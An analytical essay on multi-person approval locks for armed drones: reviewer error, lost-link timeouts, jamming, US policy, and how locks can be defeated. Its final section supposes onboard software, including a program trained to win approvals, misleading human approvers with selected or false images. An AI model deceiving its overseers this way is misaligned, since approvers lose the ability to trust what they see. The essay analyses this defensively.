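Suppose that one reviewer fails to notice 20% of wrong targets. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss the same wrong target is

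0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a misleading display that all three share. In every 1,000 wrong targets, the display fools everybody on 100. On the other 900, each reviewer independently misses 100, or one in nine. All three miss

100 + 900 × (1/9)³ = 101,

or about 10%. Three reviewers are still twice as good as one, but more than twelve times worse than the first calculation suggested.

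| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Three reviewers, independent mistakes | 8 |
| Three reviewers, shared display | 101 |
| Four reviewers, shared display | 100 |
| Three reviewers, one with separate information | 22 |
| Any two of three reviewers, independent mistakes | 104 |

Adding a fourth person who uses the same display catches almost no additional errors, because all four share its weaknesses. Giving one of the three a separate source of information is far more effective, even though the table assumes that this person still misses 20% of wrong targets, independently of the other two. The last row is another argument against a 2-of-3 rule, which lets through as many wrong targets with completely independent reviewers as a 3-of-3 rule does with a bad display.

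Loafing would have to be severe to weaken the review as much as the shared display does. If the reviewers' mistakes stayed independent, each reviewer would have to miss about 58% of wrong targets before the three together missed as many as one careful person.

The best reply to Sagan is to give the three approvers different jobs and different evidence. Norman points out that an extra check helps only if it is independent of the existing ones, and approvers who differ in this way come closer to independence than three people repeating one task. If the operator watches the drone's video while the commander looks at a map of friendly positions from another system, a misleading camera angle can deceive the operator without affecting what the commander sees. Different jobs alone are not enough, because an operator and a lawyer who look at the same blurred image are relying on the same poor evidence.

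Agreement between people in different positions does not prove that they are independent either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported seeing them through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led both teams to expect an enemy, making their reports less independent than they seemed. The platoon had also been fighting for twenty hours.

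Wrong refusals add up just as missing replies do. If each of three reviewers independently refuses 10% of legitimate targets, a rule requiring all three to approve blocks about 27% of them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had to approve attacks based on a computer's classification. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed they were the target. A British board of inquiry found that the soldiers had about one minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived.

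Ten days later, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy Hornet jet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the soldiers had only ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired. If so, the order led to the launch even though nobody meant it as permission to attack. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later reported that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

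Another person in the Patriot battery's control van would have seen the same classification of the Tornado and would probably have approved the attack. Someone elsewhere with a list of returning aircraft might have stopped it, but the battery was poorly connected to anyone with such a list. A minimum decision time would not necessarily have helped. ARI, a US policy group, has proposed a minimum of five seconds for autonomous attacks, and the Patriot crew had about a minute.

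The crew had good reason to hurry, because a real missile would have killed them if they had waited. People approving a drone attack on a truck are usually in no danger from it, so if they delay, they are more likely to lose the target than their lives. Requiring three approvers is therefore more reasonable for such attacks than for air defence. But this difference largely disappears when the drone is supporting soldiers under fire.

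Training people to distrust the machine would create the opposite danger. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### What designers can do

The worked example suggests that giving the approvers different data would help most, but no experiment appears to have tested this on people approving attacks. It may also be difficult, since a small unit often has only one drone over the target. An easier version would hide the software's label from one approver, who would have to identify the object unaided. This would protect against a wrong label but not a misleading image, and the approver might miss things the software would have pointed out.

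The approvers' devices could make the vote blind by hiding each person's decision until all three have answered. Holbrook and colleagues provide indirect evidence for doing this. Participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident after the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. A reviewer who sees two approvals may gain the same false confidence. Experimenters have compared blinded and non-blinded second checks in visual inspection, but that is a much simpler task than judging an attack. But blind voting also stops approvers from sharing useful information, such as a sighting of a child just outside the picture. Each device could pass on new observations while hiding the votes.

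The lock could require each approver to give a reason, such as marking the feature that identifies the vehicle as military, before the "approve" button works. This demands more than clicking "I have checked", which resembles the "Verify" prompt that failed in Skitka's experiment. Holding people accountable is not a dependable substitute. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Individual feedback had better results in a similar monitoring experiment, where people working with a partner loafed less if they expected it. None of these experiments tested a required reason directly, and tired approvers could learn to mark the same part of every picture.

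Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of the objects they were searching for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems add fictional images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A drone unit could similarly mix recorded images of ambulances or friendly vehicles into its approvers' requests.

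The tests would also show whether the approvers make the same mistakes. If each misses 200 of 1,000 test cases and their mistakes are independent, all three should miss about eight of the same cases. A count near 100 would reveal a shared cause, which could not be found by inspecting the signatures. The test messages must not contain a live gate's random number, so that approving one by mistake cannot fire a weapon. Each test takes time, though, and commanders may want to suspend testing during heavy fighting, when it would be most informative.

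If approval takes one tap and refusal requires a written explanation, a hurried person will tend to approve. Refusing should therefore be at least as quick as approving, and if designers require a reason, they should require it for approvals and make it optional for refusals. This advice comes from ordinary interface design, and no weapons experiment appears to have tested it. Making refusal easy will also do little good if officers suffer for refusing.

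Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that dashboards intended to make an AI's reasoning visible add complexity, which can weaken human control. Norman also warns that when safety measures get in the way of a job, the most dedicated workers defeat them. In a drone unit, the reviewer might unlock a device at the start of a shift and leave it beside the operator. The gate would still receive three valid signatures for every attack, but one person would be making all the decisions.

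## What the weapon does when the link to its operators drops

A three-person lock needs a working link to deliver the approvals to the drone and to let the approvers withdraw them later if, say, a school bus pulls up beside the target. A lost link, the loss of communication between an uncrewed vehicle and the people controlling it, prevents both. If the link fails before the approvals arrive, the lock stays engaged and the drone can't fire. A link that fails after the drone has received permission is much harder to handle.

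### Permission that lapses unless somebody renews it

Engineers usually handle this with a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals to show that the link still works. Each heartbeat restarts a timer in the gate. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, permission to fire lapses. Kongsberg's remotely operated gun uses a version of this. It sends numbered requests to its control panel and treats a missing reply as lost contact.

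When heartbeats stop arriving, the weapon locks because the approvers can no longer cancel, even if they approved firing five seconds ago. Approvals also need an expiry time, so that the drone doesn't act on an old decision while the link is working. Heartbeats need cryptographic protection, because an enemy who could forge them could keep an approval active after the approvers had lost contact. They show only that the link is working, since a device will keep sending them while its owner is asleep unless the owner has to hold down a button, as some train drivers do.

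Suppose that a one-way drone flies at 30 metres a second, receives a heartbeat every half second, and has a two-second timeout. The link fails just after a heartbeat arrives. Before the permission lapses, the drone travels

30 × 2 = 60 metres.

The weapon can still detonate during those 60 metres, and nobody can abort the attack. If the firing circuit took half a second longer to drain its stored charge, the distance would be 75 metres.

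A shorter timeout reduces the distance but locks the weapon more often when nothing is seriously wrong. Suppose three people approve the attack when the drone is 600 metres from its target. The approach takes 20 seconds, during which the control station sends 40 heartbeats, each with an independent 10% chance of going missing. With a half-second timeout, one missing heartbeat locks the weapon, and the chance that all 40 arrive is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. With a two-second timeout, the weapon locks only if four in a row go missing.

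| Timeout | Missing heartbeats needed to lock the weapon | Distance flown on old permission | Chance of a false lockout during the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 15 metres | 98.5% |
| 1 second | 2 in a row | 30 metres | 30% |
| 2 seconds | 4 in a row | 60 metres | 0.3% |
| 3 seconds | 6 in a row | 90 metres | 0.003% |

These invented figures make the longer timeouts look better than they would be in practice, because radio losses tend to come in bursts. A drone that passes behind an apartment block for four seconds loses eight heartbeats in a row, which would lock the weapon under any of the four timeouts, just as four seconds of jamming would.

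Sending heartbeats more often would allow a shorter timeout with fewer false lockouts, but it would use more of the radio link's capacity. Three ordinary signatures take about 0.16 seconds to send at 9,600 bits per second, so if all three approvers' devices each signed two heartbeats a second, the signatures alone would fill about a third of such a link. More transmissions also give the enemy more chances to locate the sender.

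### The aircraft around the locked weapon

When the permission lapses, the weapon goes into its safe state, but the aircraft may still be several hundred metres up with a live munition and a draining battery. Its designers have to choose in advance what it will do next, and every option has a hazard.

| Behaviour | Reason to choose it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | The link may come back after a short gap | The drone uses up its battery within range of the jammer and of anyone shooting at it |
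| Return | The unit gets its drone back | It carries a munition towards its own side, may lead the enemy to the launch team, and needs navigation that the jammer may also have disrupted |
| Land | The flight ends under control | An enemy soldier or a child may find the munition |
| Continue sensing | The target stays in view, so people can decide quickly if the link returns | Tracking software may switch to a different object while nobody is watching |
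| Disable itself | A finder learns less from the electronics | The unit loses the drone, and the wreck may fall on someone |

Using the warhead to disable the drone would defeat the purpose of the lock, because it would require a firing signal that three people had not approved. An enemy who could trigger the self-destruct routine could then bypass the lock. The drone could instead erase its memory and stop its motors, though this would leave an unexploded charge on the ground.

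The behaviour chosen for a lost link may also fail. On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to bring it down came only "after exhausting all options" for regaining control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which draws on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. It reports that an F-15E fighter knocked out the drone's engine with a missile, and that the drone's controller regained control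 at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

A lock on the Reaper's weapons would not have solved this problem, because the aircraft was about to carry them into another country whether or not they could fire. Five months earlier, a smaller Predator carrying one Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station over another operating area and crashed without returning to its base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator vanished in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission. When the Air Force released its findings in January 2019, it still did not know where the aircraft was or why the crew could not restore the satellite link, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

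A programmed return failed near Washington on 2 August 2010, when the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1,400 kilograms, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter should have flown straight back to the airfield, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman said, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles north and northwest into restricted airspace, Navy captain Tim Dunigan told Aviation Week, as reported in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). It was then about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and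 restricted further flights.

These four cases cannot show how often such behaviours fail, because drones that lose their link and fly home rarely make the news. But the aircraft were large, expensive and professionally maintained, and a cheap quadcopter is unlikely to be more dependable. The gate should therefore close when its own timer runs out, not as a step in the flight computer's return routine. Otherwise a fault like the Fire Scout's could send the aircraft the wrong way with its weapon still armed.

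### What the American directive requires

For about ten years, American policy had a rule for this situation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Those on or integrated with uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they could not autonomously select and engage any target or specific target group that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

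This rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which went through a separate approval process. It also allowed other weapons to continue an attack after their link failed. A drone could still hit a tank that its operator had already selected, but it could not choose a different tank.

The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the rule. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, but no revised version appears to be public. The nearest requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A drone that loses its link but reaches its target on time and inside the permitted area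 would seem to satisfy this requirement.

Removing the old rule may have changed less than it appears to. Under the current definitions, a weapon designed to choose a new target after losing its link is autonomous, not semi-autonomous. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that even a weapon with only one autonomous mode now has to go through the review process, although the current directive exempts some defensive systems from senior approval. Still, engineers no longer have an explicit lost-link requirement to test against and have to infer one from the definitions.

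The current directive also doesn't require a weapon to be fail-safe. It counts jamming and degraded communications as failures, and it requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to acceptable levels. But it states that they don't have to minimize the risk by making a weapon that never attacks. An army could therefore comply with either a drone whose three-person lock prevents firing when the link drops or a drone that finishes its attack.

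### A target approved before the link failed

Some weapons are designed to continue an attack after losing the link to their operators. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a one-way drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although human operators piloted them until the final dive.

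Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, describes a similar division of labour in Ukraine in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. Where jamming cuts the link, the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in two seconds, so a gate with a two-second timeout would stop any attack in which the link failed farther than that from the target. It would therefore block most of the attacks that lock-on guidance is meant to complete.

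There is a reasonable argument for letting the drone continue an approved attack after the link drops. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, even though it may be in the air for more than ten seconds, and armies do not regard every shell as an autonomous weapon. If three people have approved an attack on a truck and the drone hits that truck ten seconds later, it has done what they wanted.

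A shell flies towards the place where its crew aimed it, whatever happens there in the meantime. A homing drone that has lost its link depends on its tracking software, which could switch to another vehicle before impact. The driver of a targeted truck could also get out and surrender, and the approvers would have no way to stop the attack.

The older an approval is, the more dangerous it is to act on. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, each tank could have driven 10 kilometres in any direction, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. If the software found a tank there, it would have to guess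 whether the tank belonged to the original formation, and the commander's approval would be of little help.

Approval given before the link drops stays accurate much longer for a fixed target, since an airfield will still be in the same place 20 minutes later. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal. But the drones could also identify and prioritize targets with their own cameras, so software may have made some of the selections within a group.

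A designer could let the approvers decide each case by adding a line to the message they sign, stating how many seconds, if any, the drone has to finish the attack after the link drops. They might allow 15 seconds for a radar on an empty hill and none for a truck in a town. The gate would enforce the limit with its own timer. This leaves the choice to people who have just seen the target, instead of to an engineer who picked one timeout for every attack. But three people working in a hurry could set the limit wrong, so the default should be zero.

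### Closing at once and reopening slowly

The gate also needs a rule for when the link returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a loitering munition operating within its commander's limits. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke obscures its sensors, so its software correctly gives up permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target's track steadies for a few seconds. If one good reading restores full permission, the weapon can attack again on very little evidence.

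His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A household thermostat is a familiar example of the principle, which engineers call hysteresis. It might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because a single threshold at 20 would make the boiler switch on and off constantly. For the same reason, Oktenli wants a weapon to need stronger evidence to regain a permission than it needed to keep it. The proposal has four parts:

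1. **State the evidence for every action.** Designers list what must be true before the system may navigate, transmit, track a target, recommend an attack or carry one out. The list might include working sensors, accurate navigation and contact with the operator. Legal and operational reviewers see it before the weapon enters service.
2. **Treat loss and recovery differently.** The failure of any mandatory condition takes effect at once. Recovery requires evidence that lasts, and one clean video frame does not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted ones.
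3. **Tie the restored permission to the evidence behind it.** If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the attack, the earlier authorization no longer counts.
4. **Attack the recovery rule during testing.** Testers jam and deceive the system while plotting what it has permission to do, to find out whether permission returns too early or flips back and forth.

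How the gate restores permission after a dropout matters because an enemy can jam the link in pulses. Suppose the enemy jams for four seconds, pauses for one and repeats, and the gate has a two-second timeout and restores the old permission as soon as a heartbeat gets through. In each five-second cycle, the gate is open during the one-second pause and for about two seconds afterwards, until the timer runs out. The drone therefore has permission to attack about 60% of the time, although the approvers can reach it only 20% of the time. The enemy also controls when the gate opens, and could choose moments when the drone's camera is pointing at a decoy or a civilian car.

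If the gate required ten seconds of unbroken contact before reopening, it would never reopen under this jamming. However, slow recovery would also let an enemy who only wants to keep the weapon locked do so with less jamming. With instant recovery, jamming for two and a half seconds in every twelve would close the gate for about half a second per cycle. With the ten-second rule, the same jamming would keep the gate shut all the time, because each clean gap lasts only nine and a half seconds. The jammer would be silent for almost 80% of that time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

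Oktenli does not propose a single recovery time, because a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. A simpler option for a three-person gate is never to revive a lapsed permission. When the link returns, the gate issues a new request with a new random number, and three people look at the target again. This matches Oktenli's suggestion of fresh operator input and prevents an enemy from reopening the gate by pausing a jammer. It adds 20 seconds or more for each interruption. Oktenli's proposal is about how to write requirements and has no trial results to support it, so it is still unknown how well any recovery rule would work against a real jammer.

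### Jamming as an off switch

If the lock prevents firing whenever the link drops, an enemy can stop attacks by jamming the link, without stealing a key or breaking a cipher. One transmitter can disarm every locked drone within its range, including drones that have already found their targets, and so protect troops who stay close to it. A platoon under attack may then have a drone overhead that will not fire. Its commander may order an artillery strike on the same target instead, which could easily kill more civilians than the drone would have, or the unit may remove the lock.

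Carey concludes that approval of each attack cannot be the main safeguard, because electronic warfare destroys the conditions it needs. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other estimates put it at 15 to 20 kilometres and growing. Within this belt, jamming routinely cuts operators off from their drones, and where the links survive, there are more engagements than operators can properly review. Carey also considers a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all", because an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds makes the machine's judgment look like a human's.

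The first conclusion is hard to dispute for drones that depend on radio close to the front. The second goes too far, because hurried approval is weak but not worthless. Even in Skitka's simulator experiment, students with a faulty computer aid rejected about two of its six wrong instructions. And when jamming cuts the link completely, operators cannot give even a meaningless signature, so a locked drone does not attack.

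Carey would move human responsibility to decisions that commanders can make before launch. One is the choice of program, which sets the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much autonomy it has. Commanders of Aegis warships already work this way, choosing among prepared responses to different threats instead of approving every interception. But a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one sortie. No single program suits all three, and changing programs in flight would again require a link.

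Commanders would therefore also divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set the greatest autonomy allowed there for a limited time. Each type of drone would have a certified rating for how well it can carry out each program. Suppose one cell contains only enemy positions in open fields, and the next contains a hospital. Between 06:00 and 08:00, a suitably rated drone could choose and attack approved types of target in the first cell. When it crossed into the second, its permissions would shrink automatically, because the boundary and the time window were loaded before launch. If the window expired, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until somebody loaded a new designation.

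This arrangement would keep working under jamming, because neither a clock nor inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's own motion, needs an outside signal. But inertial navigation drifts. If the error grew by 20 metres a minute, a drone could be 300 metres from its estimated position after 15 minutes, and might be over the hospital while its computer placed it over the fields. Carey would not certify a drone for autonomous operation in a cell where its position error could exceed the cell's limit.

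Armies already have similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are map squares that commanders open to attack for set periods. The current American directive also requires limits on time and area, and Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without both limits.

A hardware gate could enforce such a map. Three people could sign the list of cells before launch, and the gate could check its own clock and position sensor against that list. The signers would have time to study the map because no target would be about to escape. But none of them would have seen the target, so there would be no human in the loop for the attack itself.

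The map can also go out of date, as the approval of the tank formation did. A family driving at 60 km/h crosses a one-kilometre cell in a minute, and no data loaded before launch would show that they were there. Carey accepts that keeping the classifications correct as the battle moves is "the real work". The scheme also depends on honest commanders. Nobody could truthfully have classified a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia as free of civilians, but whoever wanted to attack it would also have drawn the map.

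The best technical reply to the jamming objection is an optical fibre, which some drones trail behind them and which a radio jammer cannot interrupt. Carey concedes that fibre can keep human approval workable. It would suit a three-person gate, which sends little data but needs a dependable connection. However, the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so the gate would still need a heartbeat. The fibre also runs only to the launch site, so if the commander and the reviewer are elsewhere, their approvals have to reach the site by another route, preferably one that also avoids radio near the front.

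Oktenli replies that a locked drone could still do useful work, such as watching, preserving its track of the target, moving to a better position, relaying data or flying home. He also argues that the enemy is already attacking sensors and navigation, so leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged "converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. This is a good argument for a reconnaissance drone with an hour of battery left, but a much weaker one for a small one-way drone with three minutes left, which can do little except hit its target or crash. Oktenli would still let a locked drone attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would require fresh confirmation from outside for others.

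None of these replies restores an attack that a jammer has prevented. An army that fits the lock chooses to miss some legitimate targets so that its drones do not act on approvals that nobody can withdraw. Missing a truck in a town is easier to accept than missing an enemy gun on an empty ridge, and Carey's map could reflect that difference. In his scheme, a drone without a high enough rating must be under direct human control near the hospital. The three-person gate could enforce that rule in the map cells there, where a jammer could still stop the weapon from firing.

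## How such locks can be defeated

Jamming can stop a locked weapon from firing. A more dangerous attack makes the weapon fire at something that three people have not knowingly approved. An attacker can do this by bypassing the lock or by tricking or forcing people into giving genuine approvals.

*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists the adversaries that nuclear locks were meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies, who were the original reason for the locks. The designer of a drone lock should also guard against the drone's owner and the drone's own software.

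| Source of the threat | Access needed | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A transmitter in range, or a way into the network | Approval keys in separate devices, and a gate that checks signatures itself |
| Insider or coerced keyholder | The approvers, or the people who maintain the lock | A 3-of-3 rule, with approvers in different places and chains of command |
| Captor | One weapon, for as long as they like | No signing keys on the aircraft, and a gate inside the warhead |
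| Owner | Every weapon, the drawings and the factory | Very little, though a good design makes removal slower and easier to notice |
| Onboard software | The images and data that approvers see | Sensors that the software does not control |

### Outsiders on the radio link

An outsider without keys or physical access can record, delay or block messages, but cannot create a valid approval if the gate checks every signature and issues a new random number for each request. A determined outsider will therefore try to break into a computer closer to the keys.

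Defeating such locks may not be difficult. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on security tests of American weapon systems. In one test, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* The GAO partly blamed poor password management and unencrypted communications, as quoted in TechTarget's *US weapon systems cybersecurity failing GAO report says*. These tests are weak evidence about a three-person gate, but they are a good reason to design one assuming that an intruder already controls the ground station. If each approver's key stays in a separate device with its own screen, that intruder can send approval requests but cannot answer them.

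An outsider could also steal a device or its credentials. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025), a design for uncrewed army vehicles, covers this threat. In this design, one authority certifies each station's identity, and another decides what the station may do and sends out lists of revoked credentials. An enemy who stopped such a list from reaching a drone could keep using a stolen credential on it. Credentials that expired daily would limit how long this worked, but the gate would then need a reliable calendar clock.

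The design assumes that both authorities are secure, but anyone who controlled the enrolment of approvers could enrol three accomplices. Enrolling an approver should therefore require several people's consent, as firing does.

### Insiders and coerced keyholders

Under a 3-of-3 rule, one corrupt approver can block attacks but cannot launch one. The rule fails if all three approvers conspire or if someone coerces all three into approving.

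*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two of them and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but he was acquitted. Background checks cannot prevent this kind of coercion, because even an entirely honest person may give in to save a child.

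Kidnappers could force people to approve a strike by threatening their families. Requiring a third approver means they must threaten a third family, but this helps less if all three families live on the same base. The short life of each approval may be better protection. An approval covers one target for perhaps 30 seconds, so the kidnappers would need to control all three people while an armed drone was near the target they wanted to hit. Designers could also add a duress code, which appears to unlock an approver's device but sends a refusal and an alarm, though someone whose family is being held may not dare to use it.

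Pressure from a superior is a more likely problem than kidnapping. A commander who has already authenticated can pressure an operator whose next promotion depends on the commander's report. A reviewer from another unit is harder to pressure this way.

According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), NIST suggests rotating the people who share an authorization duty to make collusion harder. A conspirator then cannot count on working with the same partners. NIST also warns that requiring two approvals carries a risk when safety depends on an immediate response. An army might therefore let one person override the lock in an emergency, but anyone who gained control of the override could then fire without the other approvals.

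The most dangerous insider may be someone who sets up the lock rather than an approver. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In a drone unit, the armourer who installs the gates and the technician who loads the approvers' public keys are in a similar position. Either could disable a gate without involving an approver. An army could require two people for this work and have somebody else test that each gate still blocks the firing signal.

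### Someone who has captured the weapon

A captor has unlimited time with one weapon. If they only want the explosive, the drone's lock may be irrelevant.

Nuclear weapon designers wanted the whole weapon to be useless to anyone who captured it. Bellovin quotes one who compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. On later versions, trying to bypass the lock leaves the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. This is possible because a PAL sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, as *The secret code is 00000000*, a mailing-list post, points out. A drone's lock could work the same way only if it were sealed inside the warhead.

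A cheap munition could use a simpler version that erases the gate's memory when somebody opens the case. The sensor would need power throughout storage, and rough handling might trigger it, but a false alarm would only waste a munition. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) proposes rules that would neutralize a weapon if non-combatants captured it and make it self-destruct if enemies did. The software would have to identify who was holding the weapon, and a mistake could kill a child who had picked it up. Disabling the electronics in both cases would be safer.

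Encryption, which the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer lacked, would slow a captor down, but an army that loses drones every day should expect the enemy to read the gate's program eventually. A programming error would then be serious, because every gate of that model would have it and the enemy might be able to exploit it by radio. Giving each drone different secrets does not help with a shared error, but keeping the program short does, because engineers can check all of it.

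### The owner

The owner has all the weapons, the drawings, spare parts and trained technicians, and faces no deadline for defeating the lock. The owner can also order the manufacturer to leave the lock out.

The closest historical case is Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 4,500 nuclear weapons were in Ukraine at the end of 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained after the shorter-range weapons had gone to Russia. Moscow kept operational control, but retired Russian officers later told Pifer, a former American diplomat, that Ukrainian personnel alone had custody of the warheads in storage.

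Estimates vary on how long Ukraine would have needed to take control of the nuclear weapons. Time reported that Russian officers expected it to break the codes in six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought full operational control would take 12 to 18 months. War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine's scientific and industrial knowledge mattered more than the weapons themselves, because it would have let the country take direct control of parts of the arsenal.

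Nobody tested these forecasts, since the last strategic warheads left for Russia by June 1996. Russian officers may also have had reasons to exaggerate the danger. It is unclear whether Ukraine tried to gain control. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* mentions reports of attempts, while Robin Möser, one of Pifer's fellow contributors, writes that there were none. It is also uncertain which weapons had locks. Sinovets cites a Russian general who said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with them until 1993. Still, both estimates put the delay at no more than 18 months.

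For nuclear weapons, even a year's delay was valuable because it gave diplomats time to negotiate. A lock on a drone would cause much less delay, because the owner doesn't have to break it and can instead fit a different munition or build the next batch of drones without locks.

Ukraine also found that having the weapons did not give it a veto over their launch. President Leonid Kravchuk wanted a "blocking button" to stop Moscow from launching missiles from Ukrainian soil. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that in April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance, confirmed that Ukraine could not add one to the command system without Russian consent. Similarly, a country that imports drones with a foreign-controlled gate might be able to remove the gate fairly easily but need the manufacturer's help to add a key of its own.

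*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a similar adversary for locks on AI hardware. Governments and companies have a strong motive to tamper with such locks, because evading them secretly could bring a large military or economic advantage. The paper's possible defences include hardware that deactivates itself or deletes its data when someone tampers with it. This deters an owner who needs the hardware, but an owner who wants to fire a drone without approvals doesn't need the lock. To deter that owner, the lock would also have to disable expensive parts of the drone, and a small drone has no very expensive parts. The paper also suggests routine audits, which require the owner's cooperation.

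A lock protects only an owner who wants it, since one who doesn't can eventually defeat it. In an army, headquarters may want the lock while a unit under fire wants to remove it. Headquarters can put seals on the locks, inspect them without warning and compare each lock's record of openings with the unit's reported attacks. These measures can work because headquarters has authority over the unit. If the government wants the locks gone, nobody inside the country may be able to insist on keeping them.

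### Software that controls the picture

If the gate works properly, the onboard software cannot complete the firing circuit on its own. But the approvers may be many kilometres away, and the same software may select, crop and label the images they see and add the map position. If it sends them a false picture, it can obtain genuine approvals from all three. Changing from a 2-of-3 to a 3-of-3 rule therefore gives little protection when everyone relies on that picture.

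Operators could see the wrong image because of an ordinary fault, such as the system sending an old image with a new position, or because someone deliberately replaced the image. The GAO's testers could watch operators' screens, and one team displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue. Operators would notice that message immediately, but they might not notice that an image of a tank was a recording.

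If developers train a program to choose images for approvers and count every approval as a success, the program may learn to mislead the approvers without anyone intending it. For example, it may choose close-ups that leave out the houses around a truck, because people approve more often when they can't see the houses. No public test appears to have looked for this problem in a weapon. Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding the program when approvers make correct decisions on test cases, including correct refusals.

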